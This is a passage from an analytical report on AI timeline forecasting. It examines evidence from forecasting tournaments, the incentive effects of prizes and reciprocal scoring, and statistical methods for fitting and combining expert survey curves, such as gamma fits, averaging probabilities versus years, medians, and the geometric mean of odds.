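| Feature | How it could make forecasts more informative | How it could make them less informative |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Players have a reason to report what they believe and to separate likely events from unlikely ones | Players neglect what the score barely registers, such as the difference between 0.4% and 1% |
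| Feedback | Players who learn that their 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time can lower them | One surprising result can teach the wrong lesson, and distant events provide no feedback |
| Practice | Players get used to probabilities and to revising them as news arrives | Skills learned on three-month questions may not carry over to thirty-year questions |
| Discussion | Players share evidence and correct mistakes | Players copy one another, so ten forecasts may contain little more information than one |
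| Rivals | Players work harder | Players exaggerate in order to come first |
| Self-selection | People who know and care about the subject take part | People with unusual views or more spare time take part, and other experts may think differently |

If a tournament and a survey give different dates for the same milestone, any of the six could be responsible.

### Training and teamwork

The best experimental evidence comes from geopolitics. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government forecasting tournament and randomly assigned its own forecasters to different conditions. Friedman and colleagues later used the project's forecasts to study rounding.

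In the first year, 1,593 people took part in nine groups, which combined three training conditions with three ways of working. Some people had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes learning either to imagine alternative scenarios or to reason about probabilities, for example by starting from how often similar events had happened. People in all three training conditions worked alone, alone but with access to the spread of other people's forecasts, or in an online team of up to 25. The second year, with 943 people, kept only the probability training, and people worked either alone or in a team. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

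The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts from the middle two weeks of a question. The project summed the squared errors over every possible outcome, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those under the earlier definition, and a 50% forecast scores 0.50.

| Condition | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
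| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Teams of superforecasters | – | 0.19 |

Compared with untrained people working alone, 45 minutes of training cut the error by 8–10%, working in a team with a shared web page cut it by about 18%, and the two together cut it by 25–28%. The second year's test statistics imply effects of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for training and 0.5 for teams, which are large for such small interventions.

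People who worked alone but could see others' forecasts did better than those who could not, but worse than teams. Part of the benefit of a team therefore seems to come just from knowing what other people think. The rest could come from discussion, motivation or the extra training that teams received in working together, and the experiment can't separate these.

Training and teamwork made forecasts more informative, not just more cautious. Both improved resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Training also improved calibration in both years, and teamwork improved it in the second.

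The last row of the table is weaker evidence about teamwork. The researchers chose the 60 superforecasters for their results in the first year and then put them in teams together. No group of equally successful people worked alone, so we don't know how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from their own skill. The superforecasters also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

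Frequent revision mattered because early confidence was often misplaced. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Forecasts of AI in the 2040s are also early, so forecasters can't yet use the news that will arrive closer to the date.

Better methods can still do worse on a single question. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Good forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have earned, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31 (lower is better). Researchers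 could still compare the methods because the project had 199 questions over the two years, but there will be only one for HLMI.

All of these groups received scores and could see leader boards, so the experiment shows the effects of training and teamwork within a tournament but doesn't show how a tournament compares with a survey. The participants also weren't typical of the public. They needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests before entering, and *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

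There does not seem to be a comparable experiment with AI experts. None of the AI contests described below compared accuracy by randomly assigning experts to a tournament or an ordinary survey, or to work in teams or alone. The John Templeton Foundation describes a planned project that would study how accountability, feedback and contact with opponents each affect open-mindedness and accuracy. The project includes subject experts, but it is about human progress in general.

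### Whether taking part changes opinions

Tournaments may also change people's beliefs about matters they aren't scored on. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied this in a two-year tournament on US domestic events. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), contrasts tournaments with political talk, such as claims that a president will either ruin the economy or save it. Players have to turn such claims into probabilities and see how accurate they are, which in theory encourages them to revise their views and brings opponents closer together.

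The results, published in 2019, were consistent with this. According to the forecasting company Good Judgment, people who actively forecast had less polarised policy preferences than people who did not, described their own politics as more moderate, and attributed more moderate views to the other side. This difference shows an effect of forecasting only if people were randomly assigned to forecast. If people chose whether to take part or how active to be, moderates may have been more eager to forecast.

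More moderate forecasts are also not necessarily more accurate. If AI is going to transform the economy within five years, a tournament that draws everyone towards the middle will make the forecasts worse. This possible effect matters for LEAP because it questions the same people repeatedly, so its members might gradually come to think differently from experts who have never joined. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by recruiting new members at intervals and comparing their first answers with those of long-standing members in the same month.

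### How a prize for first place distorts reports

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts from players who want the best expected score, but players who want to win may improve their chances by misreporting their beliefs, even though this worsens their expected score.

Suppose ten players all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the player with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 100% instead, she wins alone whenever the event happens. This raises her chance of winning from 10% to 70%, even though her expected Brier loss also rises, from 0.21 to 0.30.

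The others can reason in the same way. Once all ten report 100%, they are tied again, and a player who reports less would win alone in the 30% of cases where the event does not happen. The game is stable when seven players report 100% and three report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning (0.7/7 or 0.3/3). Switching from 100% to 0% would lower a player's chance to 7.5%, and switching from 0% to 100% would lower it to 8.75%. A player who honestly reported 70% would never win, because someone else would always be exactly right.

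In this arrangement, the average report is 70%, which is the players' true belief even though none of them reported it. The median is 100%, so an organiser could recover the belief by averaging the answers but not by taking the median. Real players may not split this neatly, and if most of them lean towards the likelier outcome, the average will also exceed their true belief.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) derives the general result that forecasters who care partly about their own score and partly about beating someone else should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. This can make people with well-calibrated beliefs look overconfident. A reader who knows how much each forecaster exaggerates can recover well-calibrated probabilities, but in practice this requires knowing how much each one wants to win.

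Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose three players think a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2050, and the closest date wins. If all three name the start of 2040, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. One player can raise her chance to 47.5% without changing her beliefs about AI by naming the start of 2039 instead, because she is then closest whenever the milestone arrives before the middle of 2039.

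Some competitors do plan this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The paper points out that this wastes effort as well as distorting the forecasts, since he could have spent that time improving his predictions of the games.

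The Good Judgment Project paid its forecasters a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to gamble on individual questions. However, the top 2% received the title of superforecaster and free travel to a conference, so rank still had some value. Rank can matter in AI forecasting too. For example, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists where the organization's staff placed among the 413 entrants to the AI Digest survey.

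*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that asking many questions need not make honest reporting the best way to win. Many organisers hope it will, because a gambler's luck should run out over a long list. In one of the paper's examples, one player knows which outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and report 50% every time. If she honestly reports 90%, she beats them unless the less likely outcome occurs in more than 30% of the events. If she reports 70%, that threshold rises to 40%, so she can protect her lead by understating her confidence.

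She would have won most of the time anyway, so the gain is small. But her expected Brier loss rises from 0.09 to 0.13 per question, and hers are the forecasts the organiser most wants to read. More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also find that in a contest between two people, both will be approximately honest if each thinks she could win and neither can predict the outcomes or the other's answers very well.

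### A lottery instead of a winner

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their remedy is to let the scores determine each player's chance in a lottery. With n players and a single event, player i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (player i's score − the average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. The probabilities always add up to 100%, and a player's chance rises in direct proportion to her own score. She can't influence the other players' scores, so the best she can do is maximise her own expected score by reporting what she believes.

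In the ten-player example, a player who reports 100% while the others report 70% now has a 10.9% chance of winning if the event happens and 4.9% if it doesn't. Her overall chance is 9.1%, less than the 10% she would have if she reported honestly.

The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. With ten players, a perfect forecaster has at most a 20% chance of winning, even if the other nine get everything wrong. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate player's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

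This second version guarantees honest reporting only if players regard the events as independent, and AI milestones usually aren't, since a single advance can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science in the same month. An AI contest could use the first version, which still encourages honesty when events are related, but the best forecaster would often not win. Paying everyone according to their score would avoid the problem, though it costs more to administer and attracts less publicity than one large prize.

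### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

None of these methods can score a forecast for 2100 during most players' lifetimes. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists which research on AI forecasting should come first. One of the highest priorities was how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved.

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser asks two groups the same question and scores each player by how close she comes to the other group's median. If her answer is r and the other group's median is m, her expected squared error is

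(r − her expected value of m)² + the variance of m.

She can't change the second term, so her best answer is the median she expects from the other group. The formula doesn't include her own belief, which affects her answer only if she uses it to predict the others.

Arguably, she will. If the other group contains capable people who have seen the same evidence and are working equally hard, her best estimate of their answer may be her best estimate of the truth. The groups can't easily agree on an arbitrary number, because they don't talk to each other. She also gets her score within weeks, and careless answers lower it. Neither is true of an ordinary survey about 2100.

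The method fails when someone knows or believes something that the others don't. Suppose a researcher has seen unpublished results and thinks a milestone has a 30% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. Answering 30% would add 0.04 to her expected squared error, so she scores better by answering 10% and withholding what she knows. If every dissenter does this, the answers will cluster tightly, and no method of averaging can recover the withheld information.

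Reciprocal scoring can also reward agreement for its own sake. If all forecasters expect the others to write 50%, they can all write 50% and receive perfect scores. A well-known published date could have a similar effect on AI forecasts, since a player who wants to match strangers might start from the last big survey. LEAP's question about the panel's vote in 2030 also rewards people for predicting their colleagues' answers, but those colleagues will vote after seeing what happened.

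An organiser can reduce this problem by asking each player what she believes and, separately, what she predicts the other group will answer, then scoring only the prediction. A large gap between the two answers would show that she knows she disagrees with the other group. Players could then dissent without losing points, although they would have no reward for answering the first question accurately.

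### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast, joined teams, argued and revised their forecasts in four stages. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks as well as AI. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions and also offered prizes for written explanations, especially ones that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) covers the AI questions. The tournament's college-educated comparison sample later answered the "1 in X" survey.

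In one question, forecasters estimated when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. In another, they estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by certain years that AGI exists. The table shows the median answers.

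| Group | Advanced AI: 50% date (5% and 95% dates) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035 and 2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029 and 2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 2046 (2029 and 2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person could move either median by years. Players chose which questions to answer. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and whether people stayed may be related to their views on catastrophe.

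After those four months, the superforecasters' median date was still 14 years later than the experts'. The two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and most of all on AI. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among the five AI experts.

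The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from one another, or because copying colleagues felt safe and the scoring rewarded predicting other people's answers. The spread would shrink in either case, so we can't tell from it whether their combined forecast improved. The experts' growing disagreement is even harder to interpret with so few people.

A follow-up survey comes closest to comparing a tournament with a questionnaire. It repeated a tournament question about the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, but without teamwork or rewards for accuracy. The tournament column below includes only people who also completed the survey, with the number of answers in brackets.

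| Group | Tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters' median hardly changed. The AI experts' median was five times higher in the tournament, but only five of them had answered the tournament question, while 23 answered the survey. Perhaps the five who chose to answer the question on explosive growth already took it seriously. If so, the difference comes from who answered, and adding scores or discussion to an ordinary expert survey would not reproduce it. The survey also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people probably answered after the release of ChatGPT, which should, if anything, have raised the survey medians.

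Survey respondents also gave different answers in different formats. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were about 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain gaps this large. Some respondents may have used "agree" to mean that AGI was a serious possibility. The mismatch remained even after months of practice with probabilities.

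The tournament also did not prevent experts and superforecasters from underestimating near-term AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did better than most participants expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Experts in the field had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively. Superforecasters, despite their records in geopolitical forecasting, had given them only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

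### Benchmark contests and Carlini's questionnaire

Questions about benchmarks don't need reciprocal scoring, because the answers arrive within a few years. In 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had developed some of the benchmarks, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind that included predicting the best AI scores up to 2024. Players can't reinterpret a benchmark score as they can "high-level machine intelligence". But the best score depends on more than technical progress, since a company can raise it by spending more on a larger model. A player who misjudged budgets would lose points even if she was right about how much performance each dollar would buy.

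*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), a questionnaire by the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini, is closer to a personal record of forecasts. It has about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. People who leave an email address receive an update every January from 2026 to 2030 on how their forecasts are holding up. They can share their answers under their own names, but there is no prize.

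The questions concern 2027 and 2030, so Carlini could not grade the answers when he analysed them a few months later. But *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows that many of the ranges had to be wrong. One question asked what percentage of human contestants the best available AI system would beat in a programming competition. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that any result would fall outside at least half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on the other questions.

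Anyone could have answered "0 to 100" and been certain of being right, but most people preferred a narrow range, as Yaniv and Foster's participants did when they chose between estimates. Carlini's respondents were readers of his website, not a sample of experts, but they were overconfident even with no prize to win by exaggerating. This helps rule out prize-seeking as the explanation for ranges that are too narrow.

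## Fitting curves to answers and combining experts

A tournament scores each player separately, but an expert survey usually reports one curve for all participants. Analysts fit a curve to each expert's few answers and then combine the curves, without showing the experts either step.

### The ESPAI procedure

The ESPAI team has used the same method since 2016. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fit a gamma distribution to them. Its density is

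f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k),

where t is the wait in years and the terms below the line make the total probability 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years without changing its form. The shape k sets the form. With a small k, much of the probability falls in the first years and the rest trails off slowly, while a larger k gives a hump some way into the future. The fitted probability of arrival by year t, F(t), is the area under this density up to t. The analysts choose the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared errors,

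(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

They then average the fitted probabilities of all n respondents at each year:

combined F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The published date of 2047 for HLMI is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it is the median of the combined curve, not the median expert's answer. Grace and colleagues call the combined curve a mixture because it is the distribution we would get by picking a respondent at random and drawing a year from that respondent's curve.

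The shaded band around the published curve comes from bootstrapping. The analysts drew 10,000 random samples of respondents from the original group, allowing repeats, recalculated the average each time and plotted the middle 95% of the results. The band shows how much the average might have differed with other respondents from the same population, not how much the experts disagree. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

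### Two parameters and three answers

A curve with two adjustable parameters can generally pass through two points, which then determine the rest of the curve. Because θ only stretches a gamma curve, the ratio between any two of its quantiles depends on k alone.

Suppose expert A gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% at 5, 10 and 20 years. Her 50% date is twice her 10% date, and a gamma curve has that ratio only when k is about 4.5. With that k, the 90% date is about 1.76 times the 50% date, or 17.6 years. The gamma curve through her first two answers therefore gives about 95% at year 20, where she said 90%, so no gamma curve passes through all three points.

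The mismatch is often small. For the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve through the first two reaches 90% between years 52 and 53. The mismatch is much larger for someone who answers 10, 20 and 150 years, because the curve through her first two answers reaches 90% at year 35 and is practically at 100% by year 150.

Adamczewski examined the 2023 fits and found the typical one acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst fits, the gamma curve closely matched two answers but missed the third, always the 10% or the 90% point, by a wide margin. One respondent had put the chance at 90% by year 150, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which reduced the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in 5,000.

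Adamczewski blames the squared-error formula and recommends the log loss. If pᵢ is the respondent's probability and p̂ᵢ the fitted one, the two formulas are

squared error = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)].

Squared error and log loss are both lowest when the fitted probabilities equal the stated ones, but they penalise misses differently. Fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% adds about 0.01 to the squared error, the same as fitting 60% to a stated 50%. The first miss adds about 0.53 to the log loss and the second about 0.02, a ratio of roughly 26.

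The squared error also helps explain why Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the number they entered for "never" (100 million years). Suppose a respondent gives 10% at 50 years, 50% at 200 years and "never" for 90%. A gamma curve through her first two answers reaches 90% after about 525 years. It misses her third answer by ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to the squared error, and it would add the same amount if the analysts had entered one million years. She gave at least a 10% chance that the milestone would never arrive, but the fitted curve leaves this out because every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%.

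These errors have little effect on the combined curve. Adamczewski refitted the data with the log loss, with other standard families such as the Weibull distribution, and with curves he designed to pass exactly through all three points. Many individual curves changed, but the combined curve hardly did. He writes that he does not fully understand why, except that most fits were acceptable.

Part of the reason must be that an average of probabilities depends on percentage points, not odds. In a sample of 1,000, correcting one expert's 99.98% to 90% lowers the average by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if 15% of the experts' probabilities were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

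This is more reassuring about the middle of the curve than about its far end. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the combined FAOL curve reaches 80% only in 2843. Half of the respondents had answered no question about any year after 2073, so their forecasts from then until 2843 come entirely from the gamma formula. LEAP fits gamma or beta curves to its panelists' 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, choosing the parameters that best match the forecast quantities rather than the probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that its combined distributions may be less reliable outside the 25% to 75% range.

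### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Suppose expert B gives 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities at 20, 50 and 100 years. Vertical averaging, which ESPAI uses, takes the mean of the two experts' probabilities at each year. At year 20, A says 90% and B says 10%, so the average is 50%. Horizontal averaging takes the mean of their years at each probability. A reaches 50% at 10 years and B at 50 years, so the combined 50% date is 30 years.

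| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Expert B | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| Vertical average | About 6 years | 20 years | 80 to 90 years |
| Horizontal average | 12.5 years | 30 years | 60 years |

The vertical average suits someone who thinks either A or B is right but cannot tell which. It keeps A's early dates and B's late ones, and rises slowly around year 20, when A thinks the milestone has almost certainly arrived and B thinks it probably has not. The horizontal average is a compromise between their dates, and is more suitable if A and B are wrong in opposite directions.

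The vertical average is also wider, because it includes the disagreement between the experts as well as their own uncertainty. In the earlier example of three experts with standard deviations of 15 years, the vertical average has a standard deviation of about 17 years. The horizontal average has a standard deviation of 15 years if the three curves have the same form. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that the two averages have the same mean and that the horizontal one always has the lower variance.

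Lichtendahl and colleagues found that horizontal averaging did better than vertical averaging on economists' forecasts of output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the vertical average was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The horizontal average has a lower variance, which helps when the vertical average is too wide. Its advantage in the overconfident case is more surprising, but they point out that the horizontal average also has a different shape, which can still make it the better forecast.

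*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reached a less favourable conclusion from 49 studies of expert judgement done after 2006. Horizontal averages were the most informative of the combinations it compared, but the true values fell between their quantiles less often than they should have. The averages failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level in 28 of the 49 studies, whereas perfectly calibrated forecasts would fail in two or three.

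This may be because the experts in those studies gave ranges that were too narrow. Horizontal averaging keeps narrow ranges narrow, while vertical averaging widens them when experts disagree. Ranges were also too narrow in general-knowledge experiments and in Carlini's questionnaire, which favours the vertical method for AI. But the amount of widening depends on how much the experts disagree, not on how overconfident they are, so vertical averaging doesn't widen the range if everyone on a panel is overconfident about the same date.

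It also makes the spread depend on who takes part. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) examines this problem in the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasters, more than half of whom do not take part regularly. The combined forecast can widen or narrow just because one person with unusual views joins or leaves. One person has little influence in a sample as large as ESPAI's, but could matter in a small subgroup of a panel such as LEAP.

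Choosing between the two averages is easier for ESPAI than this evidence suggests, because a few very late answers make the mean of the years useless, as they did for FAOL. The table shows the HLMI answers from the 2023 fixed-probabilities group.

| Probability of HLMI | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 1,310 years | 20 years |
| 90% | About 457,000 years | 50 years |

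This group had about 860 people, so one answer of a million years adds more than 1,100 years to the mean and could account for most of the 1,310. Vertical averaging avoids this problem because an expert who says a thousand years and one who says a million both add almost nothing to the probability for 2050.

Analysts could instead take the geometric mean of the years, which is the nth root of the product of the n dates. For A and B, it puts the 50% date at about 22 years. It is much less sensitive to a million-year answer. However, a single answer of zero years would make the combined date zero, and the result still depends on the number entered for "never". Adamczewski considered this method but rejected it.

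### Taking the median

The median uses only the middle expert at each point on the curve. Suppose expert C gives 10, 25 and 60 years, so her dates always fall between A's and B's. The combined 50% date is then 25 years, the same as hers. At year 25, A's probability is above 50%, B's is below 50% and C's is exactly 50%, so taking the median of the probabilities gives the same date as taking the median of the years.

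This agreement holds because at least half of the experts give a probability of p or more at year t exactly when at least half of them reach p by year t. It can fail with an even number of experts, because analysts usually average the middle two and must again choose whether to do so vertically or horizontally. With only A and B, the "median" is 20 years vertically and 30 years horizontally. In a large sample, the middle two experts are usually so close that the choice makes no difference.

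*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) establishes this equivalence under certain conditions and shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. AI researchers are not independent, because they read the same papers and see the same product launches, and nobody knows whether their long-range forecasts are well calibrated.

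Adamczewski compared the mean and the median of probabilities in the 2023 ESPAI data for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations. In each case, the median curve started below the mean curve, giving later dates, and eventually overtook it. The median forecast was therefore more confident, with more of the probability concentrated in a shorter period.

The FAOL answers show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities, and a minority give high ones that pull the mean up. The raw answers have the same skew. In the fixed-years group, the mean probability of FAOL within 20 years was 12% and the median was 2%. Within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median was 10%. By 2500, most of the fitted curves are close to 100%, and a minority with lower probabilities pull the mean down.

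In between, for 2080 and 2100, the curves form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, which can make the median unstable. If 51% of a panel say 2% and 49% say 98%, the median is 2%. If two people in every hundred switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean rises only from about 49% to 51%. Neither mean describes a typical expert, because hardly anyone is near the middle. The HLMI answers are less skewed and do not split into two groups.

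Adamczewski prefers the median, but only because it gives the same answer in both directions. He has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. His headline estimate, which reaches 50% in 2073, also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, so it does not show the effect of the median alone.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, had already used the median in a 2018 survey at three AI conferences, which received 164 complete responses. Participants gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do various shares of the tasks people are paid to do, either with many separate systems or with one broadly capable system. The researchers fitted gamma curves by least squares, as ESPAI does, but combined them using the method of Hora and colleagues. The table shows the number of years until a 50% probability.

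| Share of tasks and type of AI | Mean answer | Median answer | Median of fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate systems | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| 90%, separate systems | 65 | 25 | 25 |
| 90%, one system | 61 | 32.5 | 33 |
| 99%, separate systems | 78 | 50 | 50 |
| 99%, one system | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The means are roughly one and a half to two and a half times the medians, even though Gruetzemacher and colleagues had removed the most extreme answers. They treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical analysis. This excluded 15 answers for each of the two 99% scenarios, which a median could have included. Without the 15 latest of 164 answers, the median falls at about the 45th percentile of the full sample, so the combined date is somewhat too early.

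### Averaging odds

The mean of probabilities barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, her estimate is ten times lower, but the mean falls only to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds reflects this difference more strongly. It converts each probability to odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9:

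√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0335, which is a probability of about 3.2%.

For 0.1% and 10%, the same calculation gives about 1.0%. The table also shows what happens when a third expert says 5%.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 5% and 10% | 5.3% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 0.1%, 5% and 10% | 5.0% | 5% | 1.8% |

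The method is attractive if an expert who says 0.1% has good reasons for being so sure, but it gives her too much influence if she is overconfident or typed a very small number only to mean "unlikely".

An answer of 0% is worse still, because its odds are zero. That makes the product zero, so the combined probability is 0% even if 999 other experts say 50%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If the sample contains both, the result is undefined. This is a practical problem because an expert who believes 0.4% may well round it to 0.

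The problem is common in ESPAI, where Adamczewski found that many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 at nearly any date. Computer arithmetic adds a bias, because it can store a probability of 10^(−18) but rounds 1 − 10^(−18) to exactly 1. Extreme confidence that a milestone will have arrived can therefore force the result to 100%, while equally extreme doubt has only a limited effect. Better software could fix the rounding, but not the many answers of exactly 0% or 100% that respondents entered themselves.

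The method can work on other data. David Atkinson, who was updating a review of AI timelines for the research organisation Epoch, fitted gamma curves to individual AGI forecasts and combined them with the geometric mean of odds. He obtained a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which he described as "pretty similar" to the result of a different method. None of the curves can have been at zero in 2030, because a single zero would have made the combined probability zero.

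### Capping extreme answers

Analysts can rescue the geometric mean of odds by capping, which statisticians call winsorizing. They replace every probability below a chosen floor with the floor, and every probability above a matching ceiling with the ceiling. The difficulty is choosing the floor. Suppose nine experts say 10% and one says 0%:

| Floor | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
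| 1 in a million | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 8.0% |

The mean of these ten answers is 9%, with no capping needed. With capping, the combined figure depends heavily on the analysts' judgement, because the expert who said 0% did not indicate which floor would best represent her view. Adamczewski therefore does not consider capping suitable for a headline result.

He found that, on the ESPAI data, the mean of probabilities was roughly equal to the geometric mean of odds with a floor of about 10% and a ceiling of about 90%, so taking the mean is like ignoring any confidence beyond those levels. He finds this excessive, since the fixed-probabilities questions explicitly asked for 10% and 90% dates.

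The next table summarises how one extreme answer can affect each method in a sample of n experts.

| Method | One answer of 0% or 100% | One answer of a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Moves the result by at most 100/n percentage points | Has about the same effect as any other very late date |
| Mean of years | Does not arise directly | Adds about 1,000,000/n years |
| Median | Counts as one low or high answer | Counts as one late answer |
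| Geometric mean of odds | Forces the result to 0% or 100% | Pulls early probabilities close to 0% |

### Extremizing

All of these methods produce a probability somewhere between the lowest and the highest answer. Extremizing can go beyond them. It pushes the combined probability p away from 50% by raising its odds to a power a greater than 1:

new p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

With a = 2, 70% becomes about 84%, 30% becomes about 16%, and 50% does not change. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* argues for such adjustments.

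The usual justification for making the average forecast more extreme is that each expert knows only part of the evidence. Suppose five experts all start at 50%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the five pieces are independent, someone who had seen all of them would have odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. The average of the five estimates is still 70%, which is far too cautious because each estimate reflects only one piece of evidence.

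If five experts all say 70% on the basis of the same paper, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the combined forecast should be 70%. How far to extremize, or push the combined forecast away from 50%, therefore depends on how much of the experts' information is unshared. AI researchers probably share a lot of it, though those at different companies may know of different unpublished results. If the experts are already overconfident, extremizing makes their error worse.

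The method also treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which suits few questions about AI milestones. Suppose two experts each start with a 10% chance that a milestone will arrive within five years, and each then sees independent evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate 36%. Extremizing the experts' average with a = 2 moves the forecast in the wrong direction, to about 6%.

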